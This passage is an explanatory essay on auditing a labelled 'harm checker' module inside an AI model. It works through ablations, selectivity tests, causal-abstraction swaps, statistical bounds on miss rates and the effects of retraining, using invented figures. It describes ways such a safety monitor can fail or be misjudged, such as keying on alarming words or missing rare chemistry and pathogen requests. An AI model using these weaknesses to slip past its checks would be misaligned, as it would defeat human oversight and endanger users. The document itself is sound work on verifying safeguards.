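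Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers describe their findings, using a language model with some human checking to classify 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Typical examples were "encodes", for information that a classifier could read from a network, and "the circuit", for one of possibly several sets of parts that can produce a behaviour. The share fell to 47% when they allowed for conventional phrases. They warn against treating this as evidence that the findings are unreliable, since many researchers probably meant something weaker. But an overseer who knows a module only by its name won't see any qualifications given elsewhere in a paper.

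Counterfactual claims about the output of a designed module seem easier to establish than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They consider counterfactual claims exceptionally difficult to establish because they require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes, but here the wiring determines what stays fixed. An engineer can run the same request again with the same random choices, change the checker's number from 0.1 to 0.9, and see whether the assistant refuses. It is harder to establish whether the assistant would have refused "if the checker had recognised the harm", because many different changes inside the checker would count as recognising it, and they might produce different numbers.

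### Use and selectivity

An auditor can test the use claim by changing the checker's number and counting refusals. The table gives invented results for 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The last two columns come from a separate set of travel bookings.

| What the auditor changes | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Trips booked | Trips that meet all the user's conditions |
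|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 3% | 92% | 80% |
| Takes the checker's number from a random request | 49% | 49% | – | – |
| Fixes the checker's number at 0.02 | 3% | 3% | 88% | 46% |
| Disables a random group of neurons elsewhere (worst of 19 groups) | 90% | 5% | 89% | 76% |

In the second row, half of the borrowed numbers come from harmful requests and lead to refusal 95% of the time. The other half lead to refusal 3% of the time. The average is 49%, which is what the auditor should find if refusals depend on the number alone. If the final module ignored the number, the second row would match the first.

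The auditor holds the neurons in each of 19 random groups at their average values. Each group has as many neurons as the checker and similar activity. Disrupting the checker does far more damage than disrupting any of these groups. If the checker were no more important than a random group, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that disrupting it would do the most damage.

A control of this kind could have prevented a mistake about mixture-of-experts models. Routing statistics seemed to identify unimportant experts, because models often still work after engineers remove the experts with the lowest statistics and train the rest a little further. Engmann and colleagues argue that removing experts at random would have looked about as good, because the early layers can lose almost any experts without much harm.

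The auditor needs a different replacement to test selectivity. Borrowed numbers make the assistant refuse many harmless requests, but those refusals come from errors in the checker's named job and aren't evidence that it has a second one. Fixing the number at 0.02, a typical value for harmless requests, removes the checker's warnings without creating false ones. Refusals of harmful requests then fall by 92 percentage points.

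Under the one-third rule from the study of Command A+, no other task may lose more than about 31 points. The share of trips booked falls by only 4 points, but the share of trips that meet all the user's conditions falls by 34, perhaps because the final module also uses the number to judge how complicated a plan is. An auditor who counted only completed bookings would therefore have called the checker selective, even though it fails the rule on the second measure.

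The auditor should choose the tasks, measures and threshold before running the test, and use requests the developers have not worked with. Otherwise the developers may have adjusted the assistant, or the list of tasks, until the checker looked selective. If fixing the number changes nothing, the auditor should also disable the planner and the checker together, because each may compensate when only the other is disabled.

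### Comparing the number with actual harm

To test a content claim, the auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the checker. For the harm checker, someone has to decide whether "harm" includes lost money or only injury, and whether a disastrous but unlikely outcome should score higher than a minor but certain one. He et al. make a related point about deception. Before looking for the neurons responsible for lying, they would ask, among other things, what "lying" formally means for an AI system and what counts as success or failure.

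People can then rate plans by that definition without seeing the checker's numbers. The ratings should not come from the people or language model that labelled the training data, because a checker that has learned mistakes from those labels will agree with ratings that repeat them.

The choice of plans matters as much as the choice of raters. If 95% of the plans an auditor collects are either harmful with alarming words or harmless without them, a checker that detects only those words is right 95% of the time. If all four combinations of wording and harm are equally common, the same checker is right only half the time.

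Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about features labelled "honesty". If the honest sentences in a test also tend to be formal, the same feature could equally well be labelled "formality". They conclude that a label describes a feature together with the examples used to test it. An overseer who is given the name "harm checker" should therefore also be given a description of the harmful and harmless plans that the module told apart.

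### Swapping values with a predicted result

Agreement with the raters doesn't show how the checker computes its number. Suppose its designers think it multiplies an accident's probability by its severity. If they are right, a plan with probability 0.9 and severity 0.1 should get 0.09, and a plan with probability 0.2 and severity 0.8 should get 0.16.

An experimenter can test this by swapping an intermediate value. She runs the checker on the second plan and records the activity that supposedly carries its severity. She then runs the checker on the first plan, replaces the corresponding activity with the recorded values, and lets the rest of the checker continue. If the designers are right, the result should be

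0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Neither plan gives a number close to 0.72 on its own, so a match would be hard to explain as luck. An ablation would have supported only the vaguer prediction that the number gets worse. Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, which they call interchange-intervention accuracy.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for explaining neural networks, and as protection against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. In outline, a simple algorithm *A* is a causal abstraction of a network *N* if changes to the algorithm match corresponding changes to the network. For the swap above, this means that

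*A*(*x*, *s* ← *s*(*x*′)) = *N*(*x*, *z* ← *z*(*x*′))

Here *x* is the first plan and *x*′ the second, *s* is the severity in the algorithm, and *z* is the activity that carries it in the network. The arrow means "replace with". The equation has to hold for all the swaps the theory covers, and a full test would also include swaps of probability.

A designed module's output is easy to swap. The checker outputs a single number at a known place, so an experimenter can replace its number for a train booking with 0.95, the number it gave a plan to empty somebody's bank account, and predict that the assistant will refuse to book the train. If the assistant refuses, a high number causes the final module to refuse. This doesn't show that the checker computes harm, because the swap bypasses the checker's processing of the booking.

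### When any network fits any algorithm

Swaps inside the checker are harder to interpret because nobody has identified where it represents severity. Researchers therefore train a reversible map of the checker's activity, like the ones that separated motion from colour, then swap some of the map's coordinates and convert the result back into activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be mapped onto any algorithm that gives the same answers. Two of the assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activity and that some pattern of activity can produce each possible output. A powerful enough map can identify the plan from the activity, work out its severity and place the result in a coordinate.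 After a swap, it can convert the coordinates into whatever activity makes the network give the predicted answer. The experimenter would then be crediting the network with a calculation that the map did.

Sutter and colleagues used complicated maps to fit an algorithm to language models that couldn't do the algorithm's task, which was to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues also fitted the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the test.

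Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. But networks may store some information in ways that a linear map cannot separate, so this restriction can also cause researchers to miss a real algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. However, they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed. This suggests a partial remedy, because the complexity of the map carries some information about the network even when the accuracy does not.

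An auditor can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the checker. If the trained checker scores 92%, the swaps provide almost no support for the label when the untrained copy scores 90%, and much more when it scores 30%. The auditor should also try to fit a rival algorithm, such as one that counts alarming words.

Conversely, several algorithms can fit one network, as Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025. For example, the checker might take the smaller of probability and severity instead of multiplying them. After the swap above, the smaller value would be 0.8 and the product 0.72, so a noisy result could fit both descriptions. A plan with a probability and severity of 0.5 each would distinguish them better, because the smaller value is 0.5 and the product is 0.25.

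An overseer doesn't always have to identify a unique algorithm. If two candidate algorithms give nearly the same number for every plan the assistant will meet, the choice between them matters little in practice. If they disagree about plans that risk rare but catastrophic accidents, the overseer should test those plans. A likely minor injury and an unlikely explosion might have the same product of probability and severity, but an overseer may not want the assistant to treat them alike.

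### Looking outside the module

A claim that only one module performs a function requires evidence about every other part of the system. For the harm checker, an auditor could train a simple classifier to predict the raters' harm scores from the planner's activity. If the classifier succeeds, the planner's activity contains information about harm, but the planner may not use it. The auditor would then remove that information and check whether the planner starts to include dangerous steps it used to leave out. If it does, the checker is not the only part that deals with harm.

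A failed search is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A simple classifier may find nothing because the planner represents harm in a form the classifier cannot detect. The auditor can also delete the checker and measure how quickly the assistant relearns to refuse harmful requests, much as researchers tested models after deleting their biology weights.

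Limits on the interface can rule out some possibilities without a search. The assistant's final module receives the request, the steps and the number, so it has enough information to estimate harm itself. The developers could replace it with a hand-written rule that refuses when the number is above 0.5 and otherwise carries out the steps. Anyone could then confirm the use claim by reading the code, and nothing downstream of the checker could estimate harm. But the rule can't correct the checker when the request shows that alarming steps are harmless, for example because they describe a poisoning in a stage play.

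The planner still makes exclusivity hard to establish, because it needs the request to do its job and could learn to estimate harm under any realistic limit on its inputs.

Exclusivity matters most when an overseer wants to remove an ability by deleting a module, or to inspect one module and ignore the others. It matters less when the overseer only wants the system to refuse harmful requests.

### How much a run without failures proves

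Suppose an auditor gives the checker *n* harmful plans and it flags them all. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of a run with no misses is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The probability of seeing no misses in *n* plans falls to 5% when the miss rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper bound at the 95% confidence level. With 300 plans, the bound is 1%. If the assistant will receive 1,000 harmful requests a month, the test is compatible with up to about ten misses a month. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 plans without a miss.

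A single miss in 300 plans would raise the bound from about 1% to 1.6%. The auditor must count the miss even if the developers fix the problem immediately, because a fix creates a different checker.

The 300 plans may be less independent than they appear. If they are rewordings of ten basic schemes, and the checker either recognises a scheme in every wording or always misses it, the auditor has only ten independent cases. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut, which is less accurate for small *n*, gives 30%). The bound also applies to the mixture of plans as a whole, not to each kind of plan. If only 15 of the 300 are free of alarming words, the miss rate on such plans could still be as high as 18%.

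A test on harmful plans also doesn't measure false alarms. A checker that always outputs 1 never misses a harmful plan. The auditor therefore also needs to test the checker on harmless plans, with a separate bound on the false alarm rate.

### Retraining and new uses

The bound applies to one version of the checker and one source of plans. Suppose the checker misses 0.2% of plans for financial fraud and 20% of plans that involve chemistry. When 1% of the harmful plans involve chemistry, the overall miss rate is about 0.4%, and an auditor who tests 300 plans has a 30% chance of finding no misses. If a chemical supplier then adopts the assistant and half of the harmful plans involve chemistry, the miss rate rises to about 10%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

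Joshi and colleagues describe similar failures in language models. Classifiers that read information from a model's activity failed when the kind of text changed, and edits to a model's knowledge disappeared when someone paraphrased the question. Causal evidence can carry over to a new setting, but someone has to identify the differences between the settings that could matter and check them.

Retraining can invalidate the evidence even when it doesn't change the checker's weights. If the developers retrain only the planner, the checker still turns the same steps into the same number, but it now receives different steps. The auditor needs to compute a new bound from the retrained planner's plans and search that planner again for harm estimates. If the developers retrain only the final module, the comparison with the raters remains valid, but the final module may have stopped using the number.

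Retraining the checker puts all four claims in doubt. End-to-end training can change what a number means while the system's answers stay correct, as with the thermometer that switched to Fahrenheit. Someone who kept using the old log and its alarm threshold of 0.5 would then misread the entries.

Developers can reduce the work of retesting after each update by reusing the test plans, ratings and predicted swaps. They also need some new plans each time, because if they keep adjusting the checker until it passes the same 300, those plans effectively become training data and the 3/*n* bound no longer applies to them.

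### When a name is good enough

Few modules will go through all these tests, and many don't need to. A label is useful as a working hypothesis because it suggests what to test first, just as suspecting that a chip contains an adder suggests giving it sums. Even a wrong label can help, as when researchers used the label "find" to decide which boxes to compare with the module's output.

Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend judging explanations by their practical results, by choosing measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and seeing which methods succeed at them. For example, chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess network, and they didn't need proof that the network had exactly those concepts. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed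 there and fail elsewhere. They accept that weaker evidence may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical use.

The two views conflict less once it is clear how much harm a mistake would do. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant refused to book a hotel can reasonably start with the harm checker's log. If the label is misleading, she loses an hour and learns something about the system. An untested name is good enough for decisions like this, where mistakes do little harm, are soon discovered and are easy to reverse.

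A company that uses the checker to catch fraudulent refund requests needs more evidence. It should at least test whether the system uses the checker's number and compare that number with independent judgements, including in cases where the wording is misleading. If fraudsters send 1,000 requests a month and each miss costs €50, a 1% miss rate costs €500 a month. Collecting 30,000 independent cases to lower the bound on the miss rate further would probably cost more than it saved. The company will also discover many misses through its accounts, so it can keep checking the label.

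If a harm checker is the only barrier between a user and instructions for making a pathogen, one miss could be irreversible, and nobody may learn of it in time. The auditor would need to show that the miss rate is very low, but may be unable to find even 300 independent, realistic test cases. More swaps and ablations can't supply the missing cases. The developers would have to restrict what the assistant can do, or add a safeguard that works even if the module doesn't check for harm.
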